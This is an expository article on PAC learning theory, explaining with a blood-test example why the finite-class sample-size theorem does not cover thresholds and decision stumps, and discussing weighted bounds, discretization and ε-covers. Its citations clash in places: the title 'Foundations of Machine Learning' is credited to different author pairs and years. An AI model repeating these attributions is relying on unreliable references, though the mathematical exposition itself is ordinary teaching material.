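# PAC learning of thresholds and decision stumps: why theorems for finite hypothesis classes do not cover them

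## PAC learning, thresholds and decision stumps defined

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for working out how many labelled examples a learning method needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable. Valiant introduced it in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), and it is now a standard starting point for the theory of machine learning.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) uses a blood test as a motivating example. A scientist measures the level of some protein in patients' blood. Patients have a certain disease exactly when their level is at or below a cut-off t, which the scientist does not know. She has the protein levels of a random sample of patients whose disease status she knows, and she wants to use them to choose a cut-off for diagnosing new patients. How many patients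 does she need in the sample?

Any real number could be the cut-off, so the learner is choosing among infinitely many rules. Courses on the subject often begin with a theorem that covers only finite sets of rules, so that theorem does not apply here. The cut-off rule is still learnable, but the proof has to rely on something other than the number of rules.

### Examples, labels and two kinds of error

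In the blood test, an instance x is a protein level, and its label y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. A probability distribution D describes how often each level occurs in the population. The learner receives a training sample S of m labelled examples, (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m), with instances drawn independently from D. A hypothesis, or classifier, is a function h that assigns a label to every instance. The learner chooses a hypothesis from a set H, called the hypothesis class, which is fixed before any data arrive. The learner has access to the sample but not to D or the target function f, which produces the true labels.

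The true error L_D(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a fresh instance x from D. The sample error L_S(h) is the fraction of the m training examples that h mislabels. The scientist cares about the true error but can compute only the sample error. For a hypothesis chosen in advance, the true error is fixed but unknown. The hypothesis that a learner returns depends on a random sample, so its true error is random too, and any guarantee about it has to allow for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

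In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero true error. The blood test as described is realizable because the true cut-off is one of the candidates. Real diseases seldom meet this condition, because two patients with the same protein level may differ in health, and then no function of the level is right about both. The agnostic setting does not assume that a perfect hypothesis exists. Here D is a distribution over pairs (x, y), the true error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y, and the learner aims for an error close to the lowest that H allows. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) credit David Haussler's 1992 work with formalizing this setting.

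### The PAC guarantee

A class H is PAC learnable, in the realizable setting, under the following condition, in which the order of the clauses matters:

> There exist a learner A and a function m_H(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D, and every target f that some hypothesis in H matches with zero true error, if A receives at least m_H(ε, δ) independent examples from D labeled by f, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε.

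The number ε is the "approximately" and δ is the "probably". If ε = δ = 0.05, then in at least 95 percent of possible samples the scientist gets a rule that misdiagnoses at most 5 percent of future patients. Neither number can be zero in general. Wortman Vaughan (2011) explains in *Introduction to the PAC Model* that an unrepresentative training set is always possible, and even a representative one is usually too small to determine the target exactly. The smallest function m_H that works is the sample complexity of the class.

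The definition fixes the sample size m before the distribution D and the target, so the same m must work for every distribution and target. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) makes this condition explicit. For example, let the instances be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … and let H contain every possible labelling of them. A learner that memorises the sample and answers 0 on everything else errs only on numbers it has not seen, and for any fixed D the probability of drawing such a number shrinks to zero as m grows. Each distribution therefore has a sample size that suffices for it, but no single size suffices for all distributions. To see this, take any m, use the uniform distribution on 1, …, 2m, and pick the target by tossing a fair coin for each number. At least half of the numbers are missing from the sample, and any learner labels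 those correctly only half of the time on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. The PAC guarantee at ε = δ = 0.05 would keep that average below 1/10, so H is not PAC learnable.

The agnostic definition has the same structure. "For every target" drops out, D ranges over all distributions on pairs, and the requirement on the returned hypothesis h becomes

L_D(h) ≤ inf L_D(h′) + ε,

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, runs over all h′ in H. When the data happen to be realizable the infimum is zero and the two requirements coincide.

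Neither definition mentions the distance between the learner's cut-off and the true one. Tassarotti and colleagues grant that an estimate close to t is useful, but they put the classification of future patients first. Closeness also could not be the requirement, because no learner can always achieve it. Suppose that half of the population has levels between 0 and 2 and the other half has levels between 8 and 10. Cut-offs of 3 and 7 then give every patient the same label, so samples from the two cases look exactly alike. Any estimate is at least 2 away from one of these cut-offs, however many patients are sampled, yet any estimate between 2 and 8 diagnoses everyone correctly. An estimate can also be very close to the true cut-off and still classify badly. If half of all patients have levels between 4.99 and 5 and the true cut-off is 5, an estimate of 4.99 misdiagnoses half of the population.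 The true error is the probability that D puts between the two cut-offs.

### Learners that fit the sample

A consistent learner returns a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the training sample. Suppose five patients have levels 2.1, 3.4, 4.0, 5.2 and 7.7, and the first three are ill (label 1). Every cut-off from 4.0 up to but not including 5.2 fits these data. The learner that Tassarotti and colleagues analyse takes the largest level with label 1, here 4.0, and Wortman Vaughan takes the midpoint between the two groups, here 4.6, so both are consistent.

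If we add a sixth patient, who is ill with a level of 6.0, no cut-off fits all six. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the rule of choosing a hypothesis with the smallest sample error, still gives an answer, but not a unique one. A cut-off of 4.0 misclassifies only the new patient and a cut-off of 6.0 misclassifies only the patient at 5.2, so each has a sample error of 1/6. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis fits the sample (with probability 1), so ERM is consistent, but in the agnostic setting it may not be.

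A perfect fit to the sample is not evidence of a small true error unless the hypothesis class is restricted. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a learner that memorises the labels in its sample and answers 0 everywhere else. In their example, points are spread evenly over a square, and half of the square's area is labelled 1. The learner's sample error is always zero, but its true error is 1/2, the same as random guessing, because it answers 1 at only finitely many points.

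### The two classes

The threshold class consists of the functions h_t, one for each real number t, with

h_t(x) = 1 if x ≤ t, and h_t(x) = 0 if x > t.

Conventions vary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the strict inequality x < t, while Wortman Vaughan works on the interval from 0 to 1 and gives the label 1 to points at or above the cut.

A decision stump applies a threshold to one feature out of several. If each patient has k measurements, x = (x_1, …, x_k), a stump consists of a feature j, a cut t and a direction, which determines whether it outputs 1 when x_j ≤ t or when x_j > t. With 20 measurements there are 40 combinations of feature and direction, and each allows any real number as the cut. The name suggests a decision tree cut down to a single question. Writers commonly trace it to Iba and Langley's *Induction of One-Level Decision Trees* (1992), an average-case analysis of a simple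 algorithm that builds such trees. Usage varies, and Tassarotti and colleagues use "decision stumps" for the class with one feature and one direction, so their stumps are just thresholds. Stumps with many features are used in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into one strong one by weighted vote. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe its use for detecting faces in images.

### How many thresholds there are

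If the scientist's instrument allowed only the cut-offs 0, 0.1, 0.2, … up to 10, her class would be finite, with 101 members. If she allowed every rational cut-off, that is, every fraction of whole numbers, the class would be infinite but countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in a list that eventually reaches each one.

The class of thresholds is uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains every threshold. Different cut-offs give different functions, because if s < t, then h_s and h_t disagree on every point above s and up to t. The class is therefore as large as the set of real numbers, which cannot be listed. For any list of numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct a decimal whose nth digit is 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. This decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

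The bound for finite classes depends on the number of hypotheses, so it gives no sample size for an infinite class. The same limitation applies beyond thresholds. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) points out that a finite-class bound by Bagnall and Stewart, which has a computer-checked proof, does not cover most modern models because a class with real-valued parameters is infinite.

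### Which sets have a probability

The step from countable to uncountable sets also affects probability. On a finite or countable set, one can give every subset a probability by adding up the probabilities of its points. This fails on the real line. For the uniform distribution on an interval, no assignment can cover all subsets, add up over countably many disjoint sets and give shifted copies of a set the same probability. Probability theory therefore assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable sets. On the line these are usually the Borel sets, the smallest collection that contains all intervals and is closed under complements and countable unions. The patients whom h_t labels 1 form a half-line, and those on whom h_s and h_t disagree form an interval, so each single threshold has a well-defined true error.

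Probability is countably additive, which means that if A_1, A_2, … are measurable sets and no two of them overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. The rule applies only to collections of sets that can be listed in a sequence. Under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 10, each point has probability 0, but the whole interval has probability 1. The interval's probability can't be found by summing the probabilities of its points, because the points can't be listed in a sequence.

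Some distributions give single points, called atoms, a positive probability. A laboratory that records every level below its detection limit as 0 creates an atom at 0. The choice between x ≤ t and x < t makes a difference only at atoms. Suppose half of all patients have a level of exactly 5 and are healthy, while the other half are ill and have levels spread evenly between 4 and 5. A rule that labels patients as ill when x < t makes no errors with a cut-off of 5. If the rule uses x ≤ t instead, cut-offs just below 5 can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, and a cut-off of 5 is wrong about half of the patients. A proof for every distribution has to cover distributions like this one.

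### From Boolean functions to the line

None of this arose in the original theory. Valiant stated his definition for Boolean functions, which turn a number of true-or-false variables into a true-or-false answer. His learner received positive examples from an arbitrary distribution and could also query an oracle, a routine that answers whether a given input falls under the concept. A single parameter set both the allowed error ε and the allowed probability of failure δ. Setting it to 20 corresponds to ε = δ = 0.05, which means that with probability at least 0.95 the output misses at most 5 percent of the positive cases, and it never gives a false positive. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time must not grow too fast as the problem gets larger. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave that condition out of their basic definition, and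 so do Tassarotti and colleagues, so "learnable" refers only to the amount of data needed.

There are only finitely many Boolean functions of a fixed number of variables, so every class of them is finite. Blumer and colleagues extended the PAC model to regions of Euclidean space. Their first example is the concept of a man of "medium build", who weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5 feet 4 and 6 feet tall. These ranges form a rectangle in the plane, whose four sides are unknown cut-offs. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, is finite. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, still gives this criterion. The class of rectangles meets it despite being uncountable, as does the class of thresholds.

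## The finite-class theorem and the step that needs finiteness

The theorem for finite classes gives an explicit sample size. Write |H| for the number of hypotheses in H and ln for the natural logarithm. If H is finite and the setting is realizable, then a sample of size

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for any consistent learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε. Blumer and colleagues credit the result to Vapnik and to an earlier paper of their own. The proof takes half a page, and all but one of its steps work just as well for thresholds.

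### The realizable proof

For a fixed distribution D and target f, a hypothesis is called bad if its true error is above ε. The set of bad hypotheses depends on D and f but not on the sample.

A single bad hypothesis h agrees with f on a random instance with probability less than 1 − ε. The m instances are independent, so h agrees with f on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With ε = 0.05 and 100 patients, a given bad cut-off fits the whole sample with probability at most 0.006.

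A consistent learner returns something that fits the sample, so its output can be bad only if at least one bad hypothesis fits. Let E_h be the event that h makes no mistake on the sample. Then, with the sum running over the bad hypotheses,

Pr(the output is bad) ≤ Pr(at least one E_h occurs) ≤ Σ Pr(E_h) ≤ |H| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| e^(−εm).

The second inequality holds by the union bound, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Requiring |H| e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives the theorem. If the scientist allows only the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.1, …, 10, she needs 153 patients at ε = δ = 0.05.

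The estimate (1 − ε)^m multiplies m independent probabilities, which requires a hypothesis fixed before the sample is drawn. Schapire and Boyd-Graber (2006), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, warn against skipping the union bound and applying the estimate directly to the hypothesis that the learner returns. The learner picks that hypothesis because it fits the sample, so it agrees with the sample with probability 1, no matter how large its error is. Since nobody knows in advance which hypothesis the learner will pick, the proof applies the union bound to all the bad hypotheses, which introduces the factor |H|.

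The sample size in the theorem grows slowly with |H| because it depends only on the logarithm of |H|. Schapire and Boyd-Graber point out that ln|H| is proportional to the number of bits it takes to name a hypothesis. For example, a monotone conjunction outputs 1 when every variable on some chosen list is true. With n variables there are 2^n possible lists, but the sample size grows only in proportion to n. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. The theorem covers even that class, although at ε = δ = 0.05 its bound is about 14 billion examples.

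### The agnostic proof

When labels are noisy, the best cut-off may itself make mistakes on the sample, so the chance of a perfect fit is no longer the relevant quantity. What the proof needs is that sample errors lie close to true errors. Hoeffding's inequality supplies this for one hypothesis at a time. It applies to averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, and the sample error is such an average, since each example contributes 1 if h mislabels it and 0 if not. For any h fixed in advance and any γ > 0,

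Pr(|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > γ) ≤ 2e^(−2mγ²).

By the union bound, the probability that any hypothesis in H has a gap above γ is at most 2|H| e^(−2mγ²). Now set γ = ε/2 and suppose that no gap exceeds it. Let h* be a hypothesis in H with the smallest true error, and let ĥ be the one that ERM returns. Then

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h*) + ε.

The outer inequalities hold because the gaps are small, and the middle one holds because ERM minimizes the sample error. Solving 2|H| e^(−mε²/2) ≤ δ for m gives

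m ≥ 2(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

For the 101 cut-offs this comes to 6,644 patients. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, lowers the figure slightly by counting only the estimation errors that matter. An error estimate that is much too low matters for any hypothesis, because ERM might choose it, but one that is much too high matters only for h*. This replaces 2|H| by |H| + 1 and lowers the figure to 6,097.

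Most of the increase over 153 comes from ε² in the denominator. Halving ε doubles the realizable sample size but quadruples the agnostic one. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) relates the difference to variance. The sample error of a fixed hypothesis with true error p has variance p(1 − p)/m. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is 0.05 if p = 0.5 but about 0.01 if p = 0.01. Errors near zero are easier to tell apart from larger ones, and in the realizable setting the learner is always looking for an error near zero.

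### Putting thresholds through the proof

Suppose now that H is the class of all thresholds. A single h_t with true error above ε still fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each h_t. A consistent learner can still go wrong only if some bad threshold fits the sample. The proof fails at the union bound, for two reasons.

One problem is that the sum has infinitely many terms, and sharper estimates of the individual terms do not make it finite. Suppose protein levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true cut-off is 5. Every cut-off between 0 and 10 then has a true error of at most 1/2, so it fits the sample with probability at least (1/2)^m. Infinitely many of these cut-offs are bad, and each adds at least (1/2)^m to the sum, so the sum is infinite.

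The other reason is that the inequality itself is no longer available. Schapire and Bigham (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, write the union bound for events A_1, A_2, …, and it does hold for any such sequence. It does not hold for uncountable collections, as the points of an interval show: under the uniform distribution each has probability 0, but their union has probability 1. (Some uncountable unions are not even measurable.)

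The bad events of a learning problem can behave this way. Draw instances uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and let the target be the function that is 1 everywhere. Let H contain the target and every function that is 1 at finitely many points and 0 elsewhere. Each function other than the target has true error 1, and it fits the sample only if all m instances land in its finite set of points, which happens with probability 0. But whatever the sample is, the function that is 1 at exactly the sampled points fits it. So each bad event has probability 0, but their union has probability 1. No general inequality can therefore replace the union bound for all uncountable classes, and a proof for thresholds has to use some property of thresholds.

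### A finer and finer grid

The bound gets worse as we approximate the thresholds with larger finite classes. Suppose the scientist allows N equally spaced cut-offs, 10/N, 20/N, …, 10. At ε = δ = 0.05, the two theorems give the following sample sizes.

| Cut-offs N | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 1,000,000 | 337 | 14,004 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 475 | 19,530 |

Each further factor of 1,000 in N adds about 138 examples in the realizable case. This growth is slow but unbounded, so the sample size goes to infinity as N does. If the scientist keeps her 199 patients and refines the grid to a million cut-offs, the bound on the probability of failure becomes about 48, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

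Her task has probably not become that much harder, since the patients are the same and cut-offs of 5.51 and 5.51001 give nearly all of them the same diagnosis. The bound grows because the proof adds the probabilities of the bad events for neighbouring cut-offs as if those events never overlapped.

With levels still spread evenly and the true cut-off still at 5, the bad events for cut-offs above 5 are nested. The threshold h_t errs on levels above 5 and up to t, so it fits the sample if and only if no sampled patient has a level in that range. If no sampled patient has a level between 5 and 7, then none has a level between 5 and 6, so the bad event for 7 lies inside the bad event for 6. The probability that at least one of these nested events occurs is therefore the probability of the largest, which belongs to the bad cut-off nearest to 5.

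With N = 1,000, that cut-off is 5.51, and with 199 patients its bad event has probability 0.949^199, or about 0.00003. The proof instead bounds the probability for each of the 450 bad cut-offs above 5 by 0.95^199 and adds these bounds to get 0.017, which is more than 500 times too large. With N = 1,000,000, there are 450,000 bad cut-offs above 5 and the same calculation gives about 17, although the probability being bounded rises only from 0.00003 to 0.00004.

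Sutherland makes the same complaint about models with many parameters, where changing one parameter by 0.00001 gives a new hypothesis that the union bound handles separately, although the two errors are tightly correlated. The bound is exact when no two events can happen together, but Bloch (2020) notes in *Introduction to VC dimension* that this is rarely the case in classification. Kakade says in *Concentration and ERM* that people often use the bound anyway because the dependencies are hard to work out.

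The bound is loose for thresholds, but it need not be loose for other classes of the same size. Langford constructs a learning problem in which each classifier reads its own feature and the classifiers err independently. A version of the bound with exact binomial probabilities is almost tight for this problem. It can fail with probability at most δ, and it does fail with probability at least δ − δ², which is 0.0475 at δ = 0.05. If all the classifiers were instead the same function, the bound for a single hypothesis would suffice. The number of hypotheses doesn't distinguish between these cases, so any real improvement has to use how the hypotheses are related.

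Even for finite classes, counting hypotheses can give a larger sample size than necessary. Blumer and colleagues call counting "too crude" in some cases, such as the class of linearly separable functions of n Boolean variables, which are the functions that can be computed by comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) of them, so the sample size from the finite-class theorem grows at least as fast as n². Blumer and colleagues' own theorem, which uses VC dimension, gives a sample size that grows in proportion to n when ε and δ are fixed.

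### No bound is not a proof of unlearnability

Kanade writes in *VC Dimension* that the finite-class result "cannot be applied at all" to infinite classes. This leaves open whether a given infinite class is learnable. After stating the two finite-class rates, Zhang (2019) points out in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Theory* that an infinite H can still be PAC learnable. Zhang uses the class of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 to show this, and 74 examples are enough for that class at ε = δ = 0.05.

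The theorem proves that finite classes are learnable, but not that infinite classes are unlearnable. Its formula is an upper bound on the sample complexity, so an infinite value doesn't rule out learnability. To prove that a class is unlearnable, one has to show that for every learner, no sample size works for all distributions and targets. The coin-tossing argument did that for the class of all labellings of the whole numbers. That class and the class of thresholds are both uncountable, but only the thresholds are learnable, so the number of hypotheses doesn't explain the difference.

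### Countable classes and unequal weights

The union bound in the finite proof still holds for countably infinite classes, such as the thresholds with rational cut-offs. The proof fails for these classes only because it gives every hypothesis the same share δ/|H| of the allowed failure probability. Infinitely many equal positive shares cannot have a finite sum, but unequal shares can.

Before seeing the sample, assign each hypothesis h a weight p(h) > 0 so that the weights sum to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δp(h). Define

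ε_h = (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the true error of h is above ε_h, then h fits the sample with probability at most e^(−mε_h), which equals δp(h). These probabilities sum to at most δ over the whole class. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h that fits the sample has true error at most ε_h.

Langford calls this kind of result the Occam's Razor bound and gives a version for hypotheses that make mistakes on the sample:

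L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Setting p(h) = 1/|H| in the bound for consistent hypotheses recovers the finite-class theorem. The weights only have to be fixed before the data arrive; they need not express beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

The name comes from one way of choosing the weights. We describe each hypothesis by a string of zeros and ones, so that no description is the beginning of another, and give a hypothesis with a description of b bits the weight 2^(−b). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show with a coin-tossing argument that these weights sum to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1 each time until the record matches some description, a particular description of b bits comes up with probability 2^(−b), and the probabilities of different outcomes add up to at most 1. Simple hypotheses then get better guarantees than complicated ones,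 and at ε = 0.05 each extra bit requires about 14 more examples. What counts as simple depends on the language, so a different code for the rational numbers changes the guarantee for a given cut-off even though the patients are the same.

How many examples does the weighted bound require? Arrange the hypotheses in a list h_1, h_2, …, with weights that decrease along it, and let the learner return the first one that fits the sample. If the target is h_n, then h_n fits, so the learner stops there or earlier and its output weighs at least p(h_n). A sample of size

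m ≥ (ln(1/p(h_n)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is therefore enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest the weights 2^(−n) or 6/(π²n²), both of which sum to 1. With the second choice and ε = δ = 0.05, the scientist needs 70 patients if the true cut-off is first on her list, 347 if it is in place 1,000 and 623 if it is in place 1,000,000. With the weights 2^(−n), place 1,000 already calls for 13,923.

Slowly decreasing weights reduce the bound's dependence on the target, but no choice of weights removes it. Because the weights sum to at most 1, at most k hypotheses can have weight 1/k or more, for any positive integer k. An infinite class therefore contains hypotheses with arbitrarily small weights, so ln(1/p(h)) has no upper limit. The scientist doesn't know where the true cut-off is on her list, so she can't calculate in advance how many patients to recruit. After training, she can compute the bound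 for the cut-off her learner returned, because the guarantee covers all consistent hypotheses at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a class nonuniformly learnable if it can be learned with a sample size that may depend on the hypothesis the learner competes with, but not on the distribution. This property is weaker than PAC learnability, and every countable class has it. The class of rational thresholds is countable, and it is also PAC learnable because it is a subset of all thresholds. The labellings of the whole numbers that use the label 1 only finitely often are also countable, but they are not PAC learnable, because the coin-tossing argument applies to them unchanged. The weighted bound gives both classes the same kind of guarantee. Blumer and colleagues describe a similar target-dependent guarantee for an uncountable class, the finite unions of intervals on the line, where the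 sample size grows with the number of intervals in the target.

For the class of all thresholds, no choice of weights gives a useful bound for every hypothesis. At most k hypotheses can have a weight of 1/k or more, and every positive weight is at least 1/k for some whole number k. We can therefore list the hypotheses with positive weight by taking those with weight 1, then the remaining ones with weight at least 1/2, then at least 1/3, and so on, adding finitely many at each stage. Because the class is uncountable, some thresholds are missing from this list. These have weight 0, and Langford notes that the bound for them reduces to the statement that the error is at most 1.

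A learner could put all the weight on rational cut-offs and return one of them, even if the true cut-off is irrational. Schapire and Boyd-Graber observe that a rational cut-off always fits between the two groups in the sample. The weighted bound then applies to the output, but the bound's value depends on the distribution. If all patients have levels within a tiny distance of the true cut-off, and the sample includes both ill and healthy patients, every rational cut-off that fits must also lie within that distance. The total weight of the rationals that close to an irrational number shrinks to zero as the distance does, so the number of examples the bound requires grows without limit. The diagnosis is no harder, though, because changing the units of measurement would spread the same patients out again.

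## Does rounding the parameter make the class finite?

A computer cannot store an arbitrary real number. The usual floating-point formats use 32 or 64 bits per number, so a program can represent at most 2^32 or 2^64 thresholds. The class used in practice is therefore finite, and every finite class is PAC learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick, and Železný (2011), in *Infinite Hypothesis Spaces*, tries the same idea before turning to other methods.

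If the program stores t in b bits, then ln|H| is at most b ln 2. At ε = δ = 0.05, the two finite-class theorems give these sample sizes:

| Bits for t | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 282 | 11,824 |
| 32 | 504 | 20,696 |
| 64 | 948 | 38,441 |

These numbers are usable because a study with 948 patients is feasible. The argument also extends to larger models. With n parameters of 64 bits each, ln|H| is at most 64n ln 2, a bound that grows only linearly in n.

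However, these bounds depend on the storage format and not on the learning problem. Going from 32 to 64 bits nearly doubles the sample size in the realizable case, for the same disease and patients. There is no such bound for a program that computes with exact fractions of any length. The number of examples actually needed is also much smaller, since 74 are enough for thresholds with any real cut-off.

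Železný himself objects that the count depends on how one writes the class down. He describes one class of linear classifiers first with two parameters and then with four, which doubles ln|H|. Similarly, if a program stores a threshold's cut-off as the difference u − v of two 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 parameter settings and the realizable sample size rises to 1,835, but every classifier is still a threshold.

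### When the argument is sound

The discretization trick works if the data use the same format as the cut-off, so that every protein level x is a storable number. For any real t, let s be the largest storable number that is at most t. No storable number lies in (s, t], so h_s and h_t agree on every level that can occur. If t is below all storable numbers, h_t labels every level 0, which adds one more function. On such data the uncountable class therefore contains at most 2^64 + 1 different functions, and the finite-class theorem applies.

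The rounding has to go downwards. If all levels are whole numbers, a cut-off of 4.6 gives the same diagnoses as 4, but rounding to the nearest whole number gives 5, which changes the diagnosis of everyone at level 5.

Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024), in *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, study learning problems of this kind, where inputs and outputs lie on a finite grid. They note that the classical bounds for this setting can have very large constants, which may depend on the input dimension, so the benefit of finiteness often doesn't show at realistic sample sizes. Their own bounds also use the distances between grid points. They represent the grid in a space whose dimension they can choose. A lower dimension gives a faster rate of convergence but a larger constant, so the best choice depends on the sample size.

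Rounding the data can also change the problem. Suppose the disease depends on the exact protein level, with a true cut-off of 5.02, and the laboratory records levels to one decimal place. Patients at 5.01 and 5.04 are both recorded as 5.0, but only the first is ill, so a realizable problem becomes agnostic. The finite-class theorem still holds for the recorded data, but it compares the learner with the best rule for those data, which may be much worse than the best rule for the exact levels.

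### Two patients between adjacent cut-offs

The argument fails if the data are finer than the grid of cut-offs. Let a < b be two protein levels strictly between the same two adjacent grid values, each with probability 1/2. For example, if the cut-offs are 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 10, we can take a = 5.02 and b = 5.07. Suppose the true cut-off is a, so patients at a are ill and patients at b are healthy.

Every grid cut-off is either at most 5.0 and labels both levels 0, or at least 5.1 and labels both levels 1. Either way, it mislabels half of the population, so its true error is exactly 1/2 regardless of the number of patients.

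The problem is easy for a learner that may return any real threshold. Once the sample contains both levels, every threshold consistent with it separates them and has zero true error. The probability that m examples miss one of the two levels is 2(1/2)^m. This is about 0.03 for m = 6, so six patients are enough for this distribution.

None of this contradicts the finite-class theorem. Its realizable version does not apply, because no threshold on the grid has zero true error. The agnostic version applies but guarantees only an error within ε of the best grid threshold's, which here is 1/2. The discretization trick therefore proves only that the grid is learnable. Learning the class of all thresholds would require an error of at most ε whenever some real-valued threshold has zero true error.

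Extra bits don't help, because any finite grid leaves gaps, and a and b can both lie in one of them. The gaps are wider between larger numbers. In a 64-bit format, those near 5 are about 10^(−15) wide, which is probably too narrow to matter for blood tests. But computers often record time as seconds since 1970, which is now about 1.8 billion. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 128 apart, so a cut-off in this format may be unable to separate two events a minute apart.

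### A grid spaced by probability

The probability that rounding a cut-off changes a diagnosis is the probability that the patient's level falls between the old cut-off and the new one. If levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10, rounding down to the nearest 0.1 changes at most 1 percent of diagnoses. In the two-point example, the same rounding changes half of them.

If we know the distribution, we can space the cut-offs by probability instead of distance. Let F(t) be the probability that a patient's level is at most t, so that two thresholds h_s and h_t with s < t disagree with probability F(t) − F(s). We assume 1/ε is a whole number. For i = 1, 2, …, 1/ε − 1, let q_i be the iε-quantile of the distribution, which is the smallest number with F(q_i) ≥ iε. Let q_0 be any number with F(q_0) < ε.

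Take any threshold h_t. If F(t) < ε, h_t disagrees with the threshold at q_0 with probability less than ε. Otherwise, take the largest i on the list with iε ≤ F(t). Then q_i ≤ t and F(q_i) ≥ iε, so the two thresholds disagree with probability F(t) − F(q_i), which is at most ε. The argument also works for distributions with atoms, since a large atom only makes several of the q_i coincide. At ε = 0.05, 20 cut-offs are enough for any distribution.

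A finite set of hypotheses that comes within ε of every member of a class in this sense is an ε-cover. Benedek and Itai used covers to characterise learning under a fixed, known distribution. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, restates their theorem: a class is learnable under a known distribution exactly when it has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. If N(ε) is the size of the smallest one, then

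(32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ)

examples are enough, and fewer than log₂((1 − δ)N(2ε)) are not.

For the upper bound, the learner picks the member of an ε/2-cover that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Some member has true error at most ε/2, so the learner only needs enough data to tell it apart from members with errors above ε. The cover is finite, so the union bound applies to all its members. The lower bound uses the fact that m given instances can be labeled in at most 2^m ways, so a deterministic learner has at most 2^m possible outputs on them.

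For thresholds, the gap between the two bounds is large. With evenly spread levels and ε = δ = 0.05, the upper bound is more than 3,800 examples, while the lower bound rules out only samples of one or two. The upper bound is larger than the 948 examples obtained by counting 64-bit numbers, but it depends on the probability distance between hypotheses, so neither the number format nor the units of measurement affect it.

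A huge class can also have a very small cover. The class discussed earlier contains the function that is 1 everywhere and all functions that are 1 at only finitely many points. Under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, any two functions of the second kind disagree with probability 0, so two hypotheses cover the whole class, and a learner that chooses between them needs one example. Kulkarni uses this class to show that a learner that returns an arbitrary consistent hypothesis can fail even though it knows the distribution.

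Some classes have no finite cover. For each n, take the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1. Under the uniform distribution, any two of these sets differ on a region of probability 1/2, so no hypothesis is within 0.2 of more than one of them. A class that contains all of these sets is not learnable, even by a learner that knows the distribution is uniform.

### Why the learner cannot fix the cover in advance

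Every distribution has a cover of 1/ε thresholds, but the cut-offs in the cover depend on the distribution, and a PAC learner must work for every distribution. Given any finite list of cut-offs chosen before the data arrive, we can put two levels between a pair of neighbouring entries, give each level probability 1/2 and let the true cut-off separate them. The list is then not a cover for any ε below 1/2.

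Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform Approximation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes*, prove a general result with the same limitation. For any class of finite VC dimension, any distribution, and any ε > 0, the instance space can be divided into finitely many cells so that each set in the class cuts through cells of total probability at most ε. For thresholds, the cells can be intervals between quantiles, with large atoms in cells of their own. The division must depend on the distribution, because any finite division of the real line has a cell with infinitely many points, and a distribution could put all its probability on two points in that cell.

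A learner could try to find the quantiles from data by drawing one sample, placing a cut-off at every level it observes, and using a second sample to choose among these cut-offs. The finite-class theorem would apply to that choice, because the list would be fixed before the second sample was drawn. One would still have to show that the first sample usually produces a good cover, and knowing the number of storable cut-offs doesn't help to show this.

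### Finite descriptions of neural networks

Researchers use finite precision to prove guarantees for neural networks, and the two-point example does not invalidate their results. These guarantees bound the difference between the rounded network's true error and its training error, without assuming that any rounded network has low error. In the two-point example, such a bound is correct but unhelpful, because a rounded threshold has a high error on the training sample too.

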